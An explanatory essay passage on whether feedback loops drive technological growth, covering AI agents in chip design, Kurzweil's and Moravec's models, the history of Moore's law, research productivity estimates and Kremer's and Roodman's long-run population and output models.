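AlphaEvolve, another Google system, improves computer code. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists circuit simplification among the uses described in Google's 2025 white paper. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU. Google's chip designers confirmed that the circuit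 still worked, and the change went into the design, though no outside group seems to have checked it. The white paper adds that ordinary synthesis software had independently found the same saving, so the change probably made little difference to the finished chip.

Since early 2026, several groups have given AI agents whole design projects. An agent chooses tools, edits files, reads the results and recovers from failures, while a language model by itself mainly produces text (Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik, 2026, *Special Research Session*). *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that an agent given a 219-word description of a processor produced a complete layout in 12 hours. The processor should run at 1.48 gigahertz, and the paper compares its performance to that of a cheap Intel laptop processor from 2011. Krishna, Krishna and Chin work for Verkor, which built the agent,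 and they reported a layout file and simulations, not a manufactured chip.

Some people in the industry objected that the agent's language models had probably been trained on free designs for similar processors. Verkor's next report, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), mentions this objection and admits that the first version had needed very precise instructions and handled timing poorly. The new version took 80 hours to build a circuit for a recent method of compressing the working memory of language models, for which there were presumably fewer designs to copy.

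In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents extended a simple processor, and the researchers tested versions of it on a physical board with a reprogrammable chip. The agents' work took 115 simulations, 40 attempts to fit the design onto the chip and 4 runs on the board. A person still set the goals, suggested directions, approved the work and decided when to stop.

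Companies that sell design software make larger claims. Cadence, one of the three main suppliers, says its ChipStack agent makes designing and verifying a chip's logic ten times as productive (Benson, 2026, *Cadence Unwraps Agentic AI Super Agent for Chip Design and Verification*). A few months later it announced a version it called fully autonomous. Neither announcement came with an independent test. Such tests are hard to run because little chip design data is public. Siddharth Garg of New York University adds, in NYU's *DAC 2025* (2025), that power use, area and crowded wiring are much harder to measure than the results of software engineering.

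Agents have also begun to work on the tools themselves. Ghose, Kahng and colleagues (2026) describe agents that rewrite the code of OpenROAD, a free program for laying out chips. This is closer to Engelbart's plan than to AlphaChip, because a better layout program would help with every later design.

Even if Cadence's tenfold gain is real, new chips won't arrive ten times as fast. According to Wong and colleagues, manufacturing alone takes three to four months. Engineers then have to test the finished chips, and often have to correct the design and make new ones. In a hypothetical 30-month project where designing and verifying the logic takes 18 months, agents that did that part ten times as fast would still leave a project of almost 14 months.

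## What explains Moore's law

Design software helped chip makers use more transistors, but with a team of fixed size it would probably have produced slower-than-exponential growth. Transistor counts have nevertheless doubled about every two years for half a century. Some people attribute this to better tools speeding up the making of better tools. Others attribute it to improvements that multiply each other, the economics of manufacturing, a target that the whole industry tried to meet, or ever larger research budgets. Several of these explanations predict the same curve, so we can't tell from the curve alone which one is right.

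### Two models of the same exponential

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil thinks that the loop produces the exponential. He reduced the argument to two equations in an essay of 2001, and again in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let V be the power of computers, in calculations per second for a given cost, and W the world's knowledge of how to build them. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power:

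V = c₁ W

dW/dt = c₂ V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂ W, which is the equation for reinvested interest. Its solution is W = W₀ e^(c₁c₂t), so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. The feedback strength f is one. The equations have no separate term for people. If people did all the research at a steady pace without computers, W and V would both grow linearly.

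The roboticist Hans Moravec got the same curve without a loop. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power instead of adding to it. One discovery might fit twice as many gates into the same space, and another might get twice as much computation out of the same gates. Together they make a computer four times as powerful. With units chosen to avoid constants, this means V = e^W. If a fixed number of people add knowledge at a steady rate, then

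dW/dt = 1, so W = t and V = e^t

which Moravec calls "a regular Moore's law". He then let computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their power. The equation becomes dW/dt = e^W, and its solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative and counts up to zero. Computing power is 0.1 when t is −10, 1 when t is −1, and 10 when t is −0.1. It reaches infinity at t = 0.

The two models differ in what an idea is worth, and each can be run with or without a loop.

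| What each idea does | People work at a steady pace, without help | Computers do the research |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a fixed amount of computing power (Kurzweil) | Straight line, f = 0 | Exponential, f = 1 |
| Multiplies computing power by a fixed factor (Moravec) | Exponential, f = 1 | Infinity at a finite date, f = 2 |

A steady exponential is evidence for a loop only if the effects of ideas add, and is evidence against a strong loop if they multiply. Kurzweil writes that innovations generally multiply. He calls his own assumption conservative and notes that stronger assumptions lead to infinity, which he finds hard to believe in a world with finite matter and energy.

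Moravec thought the most realistic version had both human and computer researchers, with people working at a steady rate and computers gradually overtaking them. Then dW/dt = 1 + V, and V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1). The percentage growth rate of V is also 1 + V, so growth speeds up only by as much as computers add to the human effort. At the pace of Moore's law, computers would contribute 1% as much as people about thirteen years before V becomes infinite, 10% as much seven years before, and an equal amount two years before. For most of its history, this curve would look like ordinary exponential growth without feedback.

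However, Moravec considered V = e^W too optimistic. New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through more of it may take more computing. He tried weaker assumptions and was surprised at how many still made W infinite in a finite time. If V is the square of W, for example because both the power of each computer and the number of computers grow in proportion to knowledge, then W = tan(t), which is infinite when t is π/2. He couldn't work out what happens between V = W, which gives an exponential, and V = W². Kurzweil answers this for a loop of this kind. Any power of W above one is enough to make W infinite in a finite time.

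In Kurzweil's data, the doubling time of computing power per dollar fell from three years early in the twentieth century to two years in the middle and one year by 2005. He explained this by adding the growing resources that society devotes to computing, N, so that dW/dt = c₁c₂N W. If N grows exponentially, the growth rate of W does too. Any model with a feedback strength of one has this property, because more resources raise the growth rate rather than just sustaining it. But the growth of transistor counts slowed after the first decade and a half, while the industry's resources were growing.

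### Moore's own reasoning

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to make each component as cheap as possible. A small piece of silicon costs about the same to process and package whether it holds ten components or twenty, so adding components spreads the cost. But one flaw can ruin the whole chip, and a flaw is more likely when the chip has more components.

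A simplified version shows how these effects balance. Suppose each component has a 2% chance of a fatal flaw. A chip with n components works with probability 0.98^n, so the cost per component on a working chip is proportional to 1/(n × 0.98^n). That cost is lowest at about 50 components, Moore's figure for 1965. It is 21% higher with 25 components and 37% higher with 100. If engineers halve the chance of a flaw, the lowest cost per component falls by half and occurs at about 100 components.

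Moore found that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component had been doubling every year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through only five points. He expected the number to reach 65,000 by 1975, and he thought that better yields would take engineering effort but no new basic research. The only hint of a feedback loop is his remark that design automation might one day turn a logic diagram into a finished chip without special engineering. His reasoning explains well why a manufacturer would want more components on a chip, but not why the number should double every year rather than every five.

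Ten years later, Moore (1975) divided the growth in components per chip into three factors in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. He compared the first planar transistor of 1959 with a 1975 memory chip that had roughly 65,000 components. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20, and finer lines for a factor of 32. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to the cleverness of designers, who had learned to waste less of the chip on wiring and gaps between components.

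Moore thought this cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines had supplied only 9.3 of the sixteen doublings, or one every 1.7 years, so growth had to slow when the cleverness ran out. He predicted a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. He was right about the pace, but growth slowed sooner than he expected. Mollick (2006) explains in *Establishing Moore's Law* that Moore was counting on a new kind of memory chip, which failed because natural background radiation disturbed it.

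Transistor counts doubled every year when technicians were still cutting layouts out of red film with knives, and every two years once engineers had simulators, synthesis and automatic layout. Growth slowed as computers took over more of the design, which counts against the view that the loop drives the exponential. A defender of the loop can reply that the early improvements were easier, and that without computers growth would have slowed much more. That may well be true, but then the loop only offset rising difficulty, which is a smaller role than Kurzweil gives it.

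### A target for the whole industry

Moore's law may also be steady because the industry tried to keep it steady. Chip makers and their suppliers have to plan years ahead, and a well-known trend gives them a date to aim for. Ted Hoff, who helped invent Intel's first microprocessor, believed that Moore meant his work as an observation, but that its acceptance later helped set targets.

Moore's law has been less steady than it appears. Mollick argues that it is a series of different laws. In 1965 it described the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. In 1975 it described the most complex chips on sale, by the early 1980s memory chips, and later processors and their speed. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he could find none that came close to the limit. His colleague Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in two popular articles in 1977 without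 explaining the gap, which gave readers the impression of unbroken growth. The pattern was more regular from the late 1970s. Mollick plotted 43 memory chips up to the mid-1990s and found that their density had doubled about every 26 months.

He thinks competition from Japan fixed this pace. Between 1976 and 1979, the Japanese government paid $250 million towards a joint research programme by five electronics companies. The next memory chip was to hold 64 kilobits, four times as much as the last. Most American firms tried several new techniques at once and ran into delays, which in earlier years would have postponed the whole generation of chips. Japanese firms instead improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier.

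Costs fell quickly as production rose, so a company that arrived late had to match prices that its rivals had already cut. A company that tried to jump ahead also risked arriving late, as the Americans did. Mollick concludes that competition hurt firms that moved slower or faster than the curve. But Moore told him that he didn't think anybody was planning a business around the forecast in 1975, so the target can't explain the first decade of growth, which was also the fastest.

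In 1992 the American semiconductor industry began writing the target down in a national roadmap. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, the roadmap became international in 1998, when Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined, and continued until 2016. Hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government worked on an early edition, according to an essay in the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). That edition set out the technology needed through 2007, starting from a time when factories made features of 0.5 micrometres and new factories were being built for 0.35. Going from 0.5 to 0.35 micrometres shrinks every length by 30%, which makes room for twice as many transistors. A roadmap is useful because a factory needs its printing machines, chemicals and software at the same time, and a supplier who is ready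 two years before the others has wasted money.

A shared target is a good explanation for steady progress, because managers can spend more when progress falls behind and less when it runs ahead. In a comment under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky suggested a similar mechanism, in which buyers care about percentage improvements and Intel spends only what it takes to deliver a certain improvement. But neither mechanism makes the improvements possible. If each doubling had needed ten times as much research as the last, the industry would have run out of money in a few years, even with a shared target.

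### Eighteen times the research

How much more the industry had to spend is something economists have measured. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, added up the research budgets of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip equipment. They divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Over the same period they take the number of transistors on a chip to have grown at a steady 35% a year. (This is a continuous rate, the same as doubling every two years.)

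Research productivity, the percentage improvement per unit of effort, therefore fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed the same, 18 times the effort would have made chips improve 18 times as fast, with transistor counts doubling every six weeks by 2014. Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure when they published the paper in 2020.

This result counts against both models of the exponential. Kurzweil's loop and Moravec's steady workers both need a feedback strength of one, and at that strength extra research makes growth accelerate. To describe what happened instead, Bloom and colleagues use the equation

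growth rate of A = α A^(−β) S

where A is the number of transistors on a chip, S is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly further percentage gains become harder. Multiplying both sides by A gives dA/dt = αS × A^(1−β). This is the same growth equation as before, with αS as the outside inputs k and 1 − β as the feedback strength f.

The earlier formula for steady growth then links the growth rate of transistor counts, g, to that of research effort, n:

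g = n / (1 − f).

Research effort grew by about 7% a year and transistor counts by 35%, so 1 − f is 7/35, or 0.2, and f is 0.8. On these figures, transistor counts grew steadily because research effort also grew steadily.

Bloom and colleagues don't ask what would have happened if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, but their figures allow an estimate. With f at 0.8 and k fixed at 0.35, the growth equation gives

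A = (1 + 0.2 × 0.35 × 43)^5 ≈ 1,000

after 43 years. With growing effort, 35% a year gives e^(0.35 × 43), or about 3.4 million. Constant effort would have produced ten doublings by 2014 instead of nearly 22, and by then each further doubling would have taken about eight years. So rising effort accounts for a factor of more than three thousand, which is larger than everything the 1971 level of research would have achieved by itself.

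The estimate depends on whose research counts. The table applies the same calculation to some of the alternative measures in the study.

| Research included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Feedback strength f | Gain if effort had stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's budget, weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 0.86 | 3,300-fold |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 0.8 | 1,000-fold |
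| Chip firms' whole budgets, with conglomerates and newer specialist firms counted at half | 26-fold | 0.78 | 800-fold |
| Intel and AMD only | 352-fold | 0.61 | 140-fold |

The last row is the least informative, because Intel was a new company in 1971, with only 0.4% of the industry's research. The other rows agree fairly well. On every measure, the feedback strength is below one, and constant effort would have produced less than a thousandth of the actual growth.

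### What the 0.8 includes

A feedback strength of 0.8 mostly reflects the fact that improvements multiply, rather than computers helping engineers. In Moravec's model, f is one even when computers give engineers no help. An idea that makes room for 10% more transistors adds 100 to a chip with a thousand and 100 million to a chip with a billion, whether or not the engineers used computers to come up with it.

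f can be written as 1 + h − d, where h is the percentage by which a 1% better chip speeds up research, and d is the percentage by which the same improvement makes the next 1% gain harder to find. Bloom's figures imply that d − h is 0.2. That would make d 0.2 if computers gave no help, and 0.7 if they helped a great deal, with h at 0.5. The figures fit both cases, so the feedback loop could have been useless or vital. They show only that any help from better chips did not keep up with the rising difficulty.

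The 0.8 figure also depends on measuring progress by the number of transistors. Measuring it by the fineness of the lines instead, and assuming that transistor counts grow with the square of fineness, would give 0.6 from the same data.

For corn yields, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at between 4.5 and 7.2, compared with 0.2 for chips. Better corn doesn't help anyone breed corn, so the loop may account for part of this difference. But chip makers also have an advantage plant breeders lack, since shrinking the pattern improves every transistor on the chip at once.

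Bloom and colleagues think that research on chips grew so fast because computers had so many uses that the gains were worth the rising cost. If so, the industry had another loop that ran through its customers, like the one for solar panels. Better chips attracted more buyers, whose money paid for the research behind the next generation. Research effort rose by about 0.2% for each 1% improvement in chips. If better chips caused all of that rise, the total feedback strength would be one. But the total comes to one for any technology in which research effort and the technology itself both grow at steady rates, so this isn't independent evidence of a perfectly balanced loop.

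### Objections to the study

The blog Nintil examined the data in 2020 and objected to several choices. Intel's budget dominates the total. The list lumps together firms that do very different work, including some that have probably never made a chip near the frontier. Bloom and colleagues also used American wages to convert research budgets in Taiwan and Europe. Between 1996 and 2015 Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold and AMD's only 2.4-fold, yet in the following years AMD's processors improved far more by one speed test. Perhaps Intel had become worse at research, and ideas had not become harder to find. (AMD may also have learned from Intel, as the blog admits, and it had started from much slower chips.)

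To get round these problems, Nintil repeated the calculation with only equipment makers and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for AMD and others. Their research effort rose about 8-fold from 1995 to 2015, whether adjusted for wages or inflation. Nintil compares this with the lowest estimate in the original study, which was also an 8-fold rise, but over 43 years instead of 20. Effort therefore grew by more than 10% a year, which would put f at about 0.7, so the criticism strengthens the main conclusion.

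Another objection is that doubling the number of researchers may not double the number of ideas, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues tried assuming that doubling effort multiplies useful research by only 1.7. Productivity then falls by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%, and f rises to about 0.85. Firms may also have spent more of their money on defending their market position or saving power, neither of which adds transistors. And if the early figures leave out forgotten companies, the rise in effort is overstated, though Bloom and colleagues included old firms such as Fairchild to limit this error.

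Nintil ends by asking why the difficulty of projects grows faster than the power of the tools. A modern particle collider is much harder to build than Marie Curie's laboratory was, but physicists now have computers and better materials to build it with. Nintil offers no answer, and β in the equation only describes the pattern.

### Intel with ten-year-old computers

In 2008, Tyler and Yudkowsky in effect argued about the size of h. Yudkowsky guessed that Intel's chips would double every seventeen months instead of eighteen if its engineers had sealed computers from 2018, and every nineteen if they had only machines from 1998. He thought that salaries and factories limited Intel's progress, and that computers were a small part of its budget.

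If computing power doubles every eighteen months, computers from ten years ahead would be about a hundred times as powerful. If they sped up progress by a seventeenth, h would be only about 0.01. If they made progress ten times as fast, which Yudkowsky thought absurd, h would be 0.5.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky invited anyone from Intel to correct him, and several readers tried. One objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old computers together and pay somewhat more. A commenter called Jed, who had spent two years in Intel's process engineering division, then explained that this would work badly because programs that run well on many processors are hard to write and even harder to change, and few people can do it.

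Jed thought progress rose almost in proportion to computing power. The slowest signal paths limit a chip's speed, and engineers find them by simulating the physics of the circuit. Better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. When they shrink a design, different paths become the slowest, so they have to simulate it again. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't known the work relied so much on physical simulation.

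But Jed's detailed estimate was closer to Yudkowsky's guess than this suggests. He expected that computers from ten years ahead would let Intel finish a design hundreds of times faster. He conservatively assumed that they would not speed up the development of new manufacturing processes at all, because much of that work consists of physical experiments. Since the manufacturing process determines how many transistors fit on a chip, transistor counts might hardly change, and Intel would probably use the extra computing for more adventurous designs. So h could be small for transistor counts, the quantity in Moore's law, even if it was large for design.

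The experiment also may not have equal and opposite effects with older and newer computers. Jed pointed out that design times had stayed about the same while chips became hundreds of times more complex, because the extra complexity used up the extra computing power. Engineers designing a 2008 chip might be unable to finish it with computers from 1998, but with computers from 2018 they would still have to wait for the factory.

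Another reader saw a way to test whether single fast processors were the bottleneck. By 2008 these processors had almost stopped getting faster, and makers were putting several on each chip instead. If Jed was right that using many processors was difficult, Moore's law should have slowed. If programmers solved the problem, Intel could have bought as many processors as it liked, and progress should have sped up. The reader thought it unlikely that software would improve at the right rate to keep the old pace. Chip makers stayed close to that pace in the following years, which suggests that something else determined it.

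Tyler thought the experiment counted the wrong effects. Intel's chips have only a minor direct effect inside Intel, he wrote, but they help the people who write its design software, make its monitors and share what they know on the internet. A fair test would replace everyone's computers, including those of the companies that build the printing machines. This is a good objection, and it means Yudkowsky's guess is probably too low even if he was right about the effect inside Intel. Tyler also wrote that people would see no steady technological progress without a self-improving system, but the falling costs of solar panels and beer show that this claim is too strong.

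### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky imagines chip researchers who run on the chips they design, which would make h large. A chip that is 1% faster makes the researchers 1% faster, so h is one. Moravec's model of computers that do their own research also has an h of one.

Yudkowsky assumed that each doubling takes the researchers equally long by their own clocks, but Bloom's result suggests that each would take them longer than the last. Adding one to the measured 0.8 gives a feedback strength, f, of 1.8. At the starting pace of Moore's law, the growth equation then still reaches infinity after about 3.6 years, compared with 2.9 years when f is 2.

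Anything that stays at its old speed matters much more. Yudkowsky supposes that the researchers also have robots that speed up along with them, and says that if hands and sensors are the limit, the calculation should use their rate of progress instead. Suppose each doubling takes 21 months of thinking and 3 months in a factory that never gets faster. As the researchers speed up, successive doublings take 24 months, 13.5, 8.3, 5.6 and 4.3, approaching 3 months. Growth becomes exponential again, eight times as fast as Moore's law, because of the factory's fixed speed rather than the feedback loop.

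### Moore's law in 2026

By component count, the law still roughly holds. Moore's memory chip of 1975 had about 65,000 components, and AMD's MI455X has 320 billion transistors. That is 22 doublings in 51 years, or one every 2.3 years on average. But AMD joins several pieces of silicon in one package, which raises the count without making the transistors smaller. Moore had written in 1965 that it might be cheaper to build large systems out of smaller parts, packaged separately and then connected.

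The benefits of each doubling have shrunk. According to Hoff, when engineers made every length in a circuit five times smaller, they could fit 25 times as many circuits on a chip, and each circuit used a twenty-fifth of the power and ran five times as fast. This gave about 125 times the performance at roughly the same cost. The gain in speed largely ended in the early 2000s, when chips began to produce more heat than designers could remove. Clock speeds rose 400-fold between 1981 and 2000, from 5 megahertz to 2 gigahertz, but have only doubled or tripled since. Nintil noted in 2020 that transistor counts were still growing exponentially while the other measures of progress had slowed.

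Transistors also have less room left to shrink. Hoff put the smallest features at around ten nanometres. Shrinking them to one nanometre, which is five to ten atoms across, would make room for a hundred times as many transistors, which is fewer than seven doublings. After that, chip makers would have to stack transistors in layers, as they already do in some memory chips, or add more silicon.

Chip makers could also run short of money or researchers before they reach that limit. With f at 0.8 and research effort held at its present level, the next three doublings would take about 2.1, 2.4 and 2.8 years, so the slowdown would be hard to see at first. After twenty years, chips would be about 80 times as dense as today, instead of 1,100 times.

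## People and ideas: a loop that ran faster than exponential and then stopped

Chip makers kept Moore's law going by adding researchers, who were not a product of better chips. But if we treat all human knowledge as one technology, people are part of the feedback loop, which makes the loop far stronger. For most of history, better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas, including ideas about farming. By the usual estimates, the world's population grew faster than exponentially over the very long run, until birth rates fell and broke the loop in the 1960s.

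### Kremer's two assumptions

The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived this acceleration from two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until it reaches the limit of what people can produce. Let A be the level of technology and p the population. Land is fixed, so each extra farmer adds less than the one before, and total output is A × p^α, with α below one. Output per person is then

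A p^(α−1)

Population grows when income per person is above a certain basic level and shrinks when it is below. Kremer's simplest version assumes that population adjusts immediately, so income per person never changes. He suggests that α is about two thirds, which makes p proportional to A³. Technology that is twice as good then supports eight times as many people at the same income.

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this half of the loop by comparing countries before the industrial era. They found that better technology and more productive land led to denser populations but not to noticeably richer ones.

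Kremer's second assumption is that each person is equally likely to invent something, however many other people there are. An idea costs the same to invent whether ten people use it or ten million, and one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. If r is the research productivity of one person, then

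growth rate of A = r p

Since p is proportional to A³, population grows three times as fast as technology in percentage terms:

growth rate of p = 3 r p, or dp/dt = 3 r p²

This is the growth equation with a feedback strength of 2, so each doubling of the population takes half as long as the last. The feedback strength for technology is 4. The assumption that each idea improves technology by a fixed percentage, as in Moravec's model of computing, contributes 1 of that 4, and the growing population contributes the other 3.

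### A million years of population

Kremer tested the model on estimates of the world's population since one million B.C. He found that the growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people. The table compares that rule with some of his data.

| Year | Population | Growth per year in the following period | Growth per year by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 B.C. | 125,000 | 0.0003% | 0.00007% |
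| 10,000 B.C. | 4 million | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| A.D. 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1650 | 545 million | 0.23% | 0.29% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

Growth rose unevenly. The Mongol invasions and the Black Death stopped it for two centuries, and the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty stopped it again after 1600. Even so, the third column rises several thousandfold, whereas it would have stayed roughly constant if population had grown exponentially. Kremer got similar results with three other sets of population estimates.

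The same curve could arise without any effect from population if ideas sped up the search for new ideas with a feedback strength of about 4. Kremer rejects this explanation because technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, and its growth rate did not rise eightfold, as a strength of 4 would imply.

### Regions separated by rising seas

His other test uses a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 B.C., melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between continents. The Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island then had almost no contact with one another until about 1500. If population drives technology, the regions with more land, and so more people at the start, should have advanced further.

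By 1500, the level of technology in five regions followed the order of their land area. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities and elaborate calendars, and then mainland Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the Australians' boomerangs and spear-throwers, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea rose. If land area made no difference, the chance of five regions falling into this order would be 1 in 120.

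This is good evidence that isolation and small populations hold technology back, but there are only five regions, and they also differ in climate, crops and animals. Kremer's equation is much worse at predicting the size of the differences. He chose r so that the model gave the right density for the Old World, then calculated the densities of the other regions.

| Region | People per square kilometre, about 1500 | Model |
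|---|---|---|
| Old World | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual population. It also needs a loop more than six times as strong as the one in the world population data. At that strength, the Old World's population would have become infinite in the 1570s.

### Doomsday in November 2026

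In 1960, three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois had already fitted an equation of this kind to population estimates going back to the time of Christ. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot reasoned that most animals compete for food, so crowding slows their growth, but that people communicate and can work together against nature. More people might therefore make growth faster. Their best fit was

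N = 1.79 × 10^11 / T^0.99

where N is the world's population and T is the number of years left until Friday, 13 November 2026. On that date T is zero and the population is infinite. The feedback strength is 2.01, almost exactly what Kremer later derived. Kremer supposes that they meant the prediction as a joke.

The next table compares their curve with Kremer's population figures up to 1980 and United Nations estimates after that, in billions.

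| Year | Curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years the forecast looked too low. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the forecast curve in 1994. But population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The forecast growth rate was 1.7% for 1968 and 3.7% for 2000. Because population had been above the curve, the slowdown took a quarter of a century to bring it below.

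### Why the loop broke

A fuller version of Kremer's model explains the slowdown without any shortage of food. There is a limit to how fast people can multiply, but ideas arrive faster and faster as the population grows. Eventually, technology improves too quickly for population to keep up, and income per person starts to rise.

Rising income at first makes population grow faster, because fewer people die young. Beyond a certain level, it slows population growth, as parents' time becomes more valuable, children need more years of education, and families become smaller. So the loop weakened itself by making people richer. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people would need to design a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold families to a little over two children. In much of the world, parents have since chosen families of about that size or smaller.

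Knowledge kept growing after the 1960s, but better technology no longer led to more people at the same rate. In the growth equation, population became an outside input again instead of part of the feedback loop. The strength of the remaining feedback depends on how much existing ideas help researchers find new ones.

### Romer against Jones

Economists disagree about that strength. A general form of Kremer's research equation is

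dA/dt = r p A^φ

where φ (phi) is the feedback strength f when the number of people does not respond to technology. In 1990 Paul Romer published a model in which φ is one. Every existing idea helps researchers, so each researcher adds a fixed percentage to knowledge, however much there is already.

Charles Jones argued in the 1990s that φ is below one. He considered Romer's value arbitrary and inconsistent with the postwar decades, when population kept growing but productivity grew no faster. With φ below one, the growth rate of technology settles at n / (1 − φ), where n is the rate at which the number of researchers grows. The same formula applies to chips, where the falling productivity of research implied a strength of about 0.8.

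The two assumptions have different consequences for research funding. Suppose φ is 0.5 and a government permanently doubles the share of people who do research. Technology grows faster for a while and ends up four times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, but its growth rate returns to what it was. If φ is 1 instead, the growth rate stays twice as high.

Jones's assumption fits the evidence better, but it doesn't easily explain American growth. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) points out that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7%. A defender of Jones can answer that ideas cross borders, and that a growing share of people became researchers. That share can't rise forever, so on this view growth should eventually slow.

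A value of φ below one is compatible with the explosive growth of the past. Even if φ were zero, so that existing ideas didn't help researchers at all, the growth rate of population in Kremer's model would still rise with the two-thirds power of population, and all the acceleration would come from the growing number of people. Kremer also looked for values that fit both the past and the present. He assumed that technology now grows by 2% a year and population by 1%, and that larger populations make each researcher slightly more productive. This gave a φ of 0.4. With a constant population, each doubling of technology would then take about 1.5 times as long as the last.

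### One curve or a series of jumps

Other researchers have tried to infer how the loop has behaved from world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. Their two main interpretations differ on whether growth has sped up continuously.

Robin Hanson thinks the growth rate has jumped. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes history as a few long periods of exponential growth. In its simplest model, production doubled every 230,000 years among hunters, every 860 years among farmers, and every 15 years in the industrial economy. A fourth phase, with a doubling time of 58 years, covers the transition from farming to industry.

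In this model, total growth can speed up even though each part of the economy grows at a constant rate. Suppose an old economy of size 1,000 doubles every 900 years, and a new one of size 1 inside it doubles every 15 years. At first the total grows by less than 0.1% a year. After 150 years the two parts are about equal and the total grows by over 2% a year, a rate that keeps rising toward nearly 5%.

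Hanson's four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%, against 10% for the best single curve of von Foerster's type. But we would expect a closer fit from four exponentials, because they have eight adjustable numbers and the single curve has only two or three. Hanson also extrapolated the pattern to a possible next phase. Production would double every week or two in the version he preferred, and every few days in a later version, Hanson (2000). The extrapolation is little more than a guess, since it rests on two or three past transitions.

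Roodman fitted a single curve, with random shocks, to world product from 10,000 B.C. to 2019. In his model, the growth rate is proportional to production raised to the power 0.55, so the feedback strength is 1.55. Each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before. The shocks allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and in some of his simulated histories the economy takes off thousands of years earlier than it did.

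He explains the acceleration with an example. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. After a generation of investment it has two units of each. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to four. With four times as much to invest, the economy then adds four units of each input instead of one and reaches six. Output is now 6 × 6, or 36, so it grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

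Standard growth models avoid this by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Roodman concludes that accelerating growth is easier to explain than steady growth. He adds that growth can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find, because a larger economy can pay for more research.

Extended into the future, Roodman's curve reaches infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. This assumes that the same equation continues to apply, and there are good reasons to doubt that it will. Production in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of his simulations from earlier data, which suggests that the industrial revolution was a real break. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. The equation also treats the years before and after the 1960s alike, although how population responds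 to technology changed completely. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, but he thinks another burst of growth is possible, most plausibly through AI.

### What the ancient data can support

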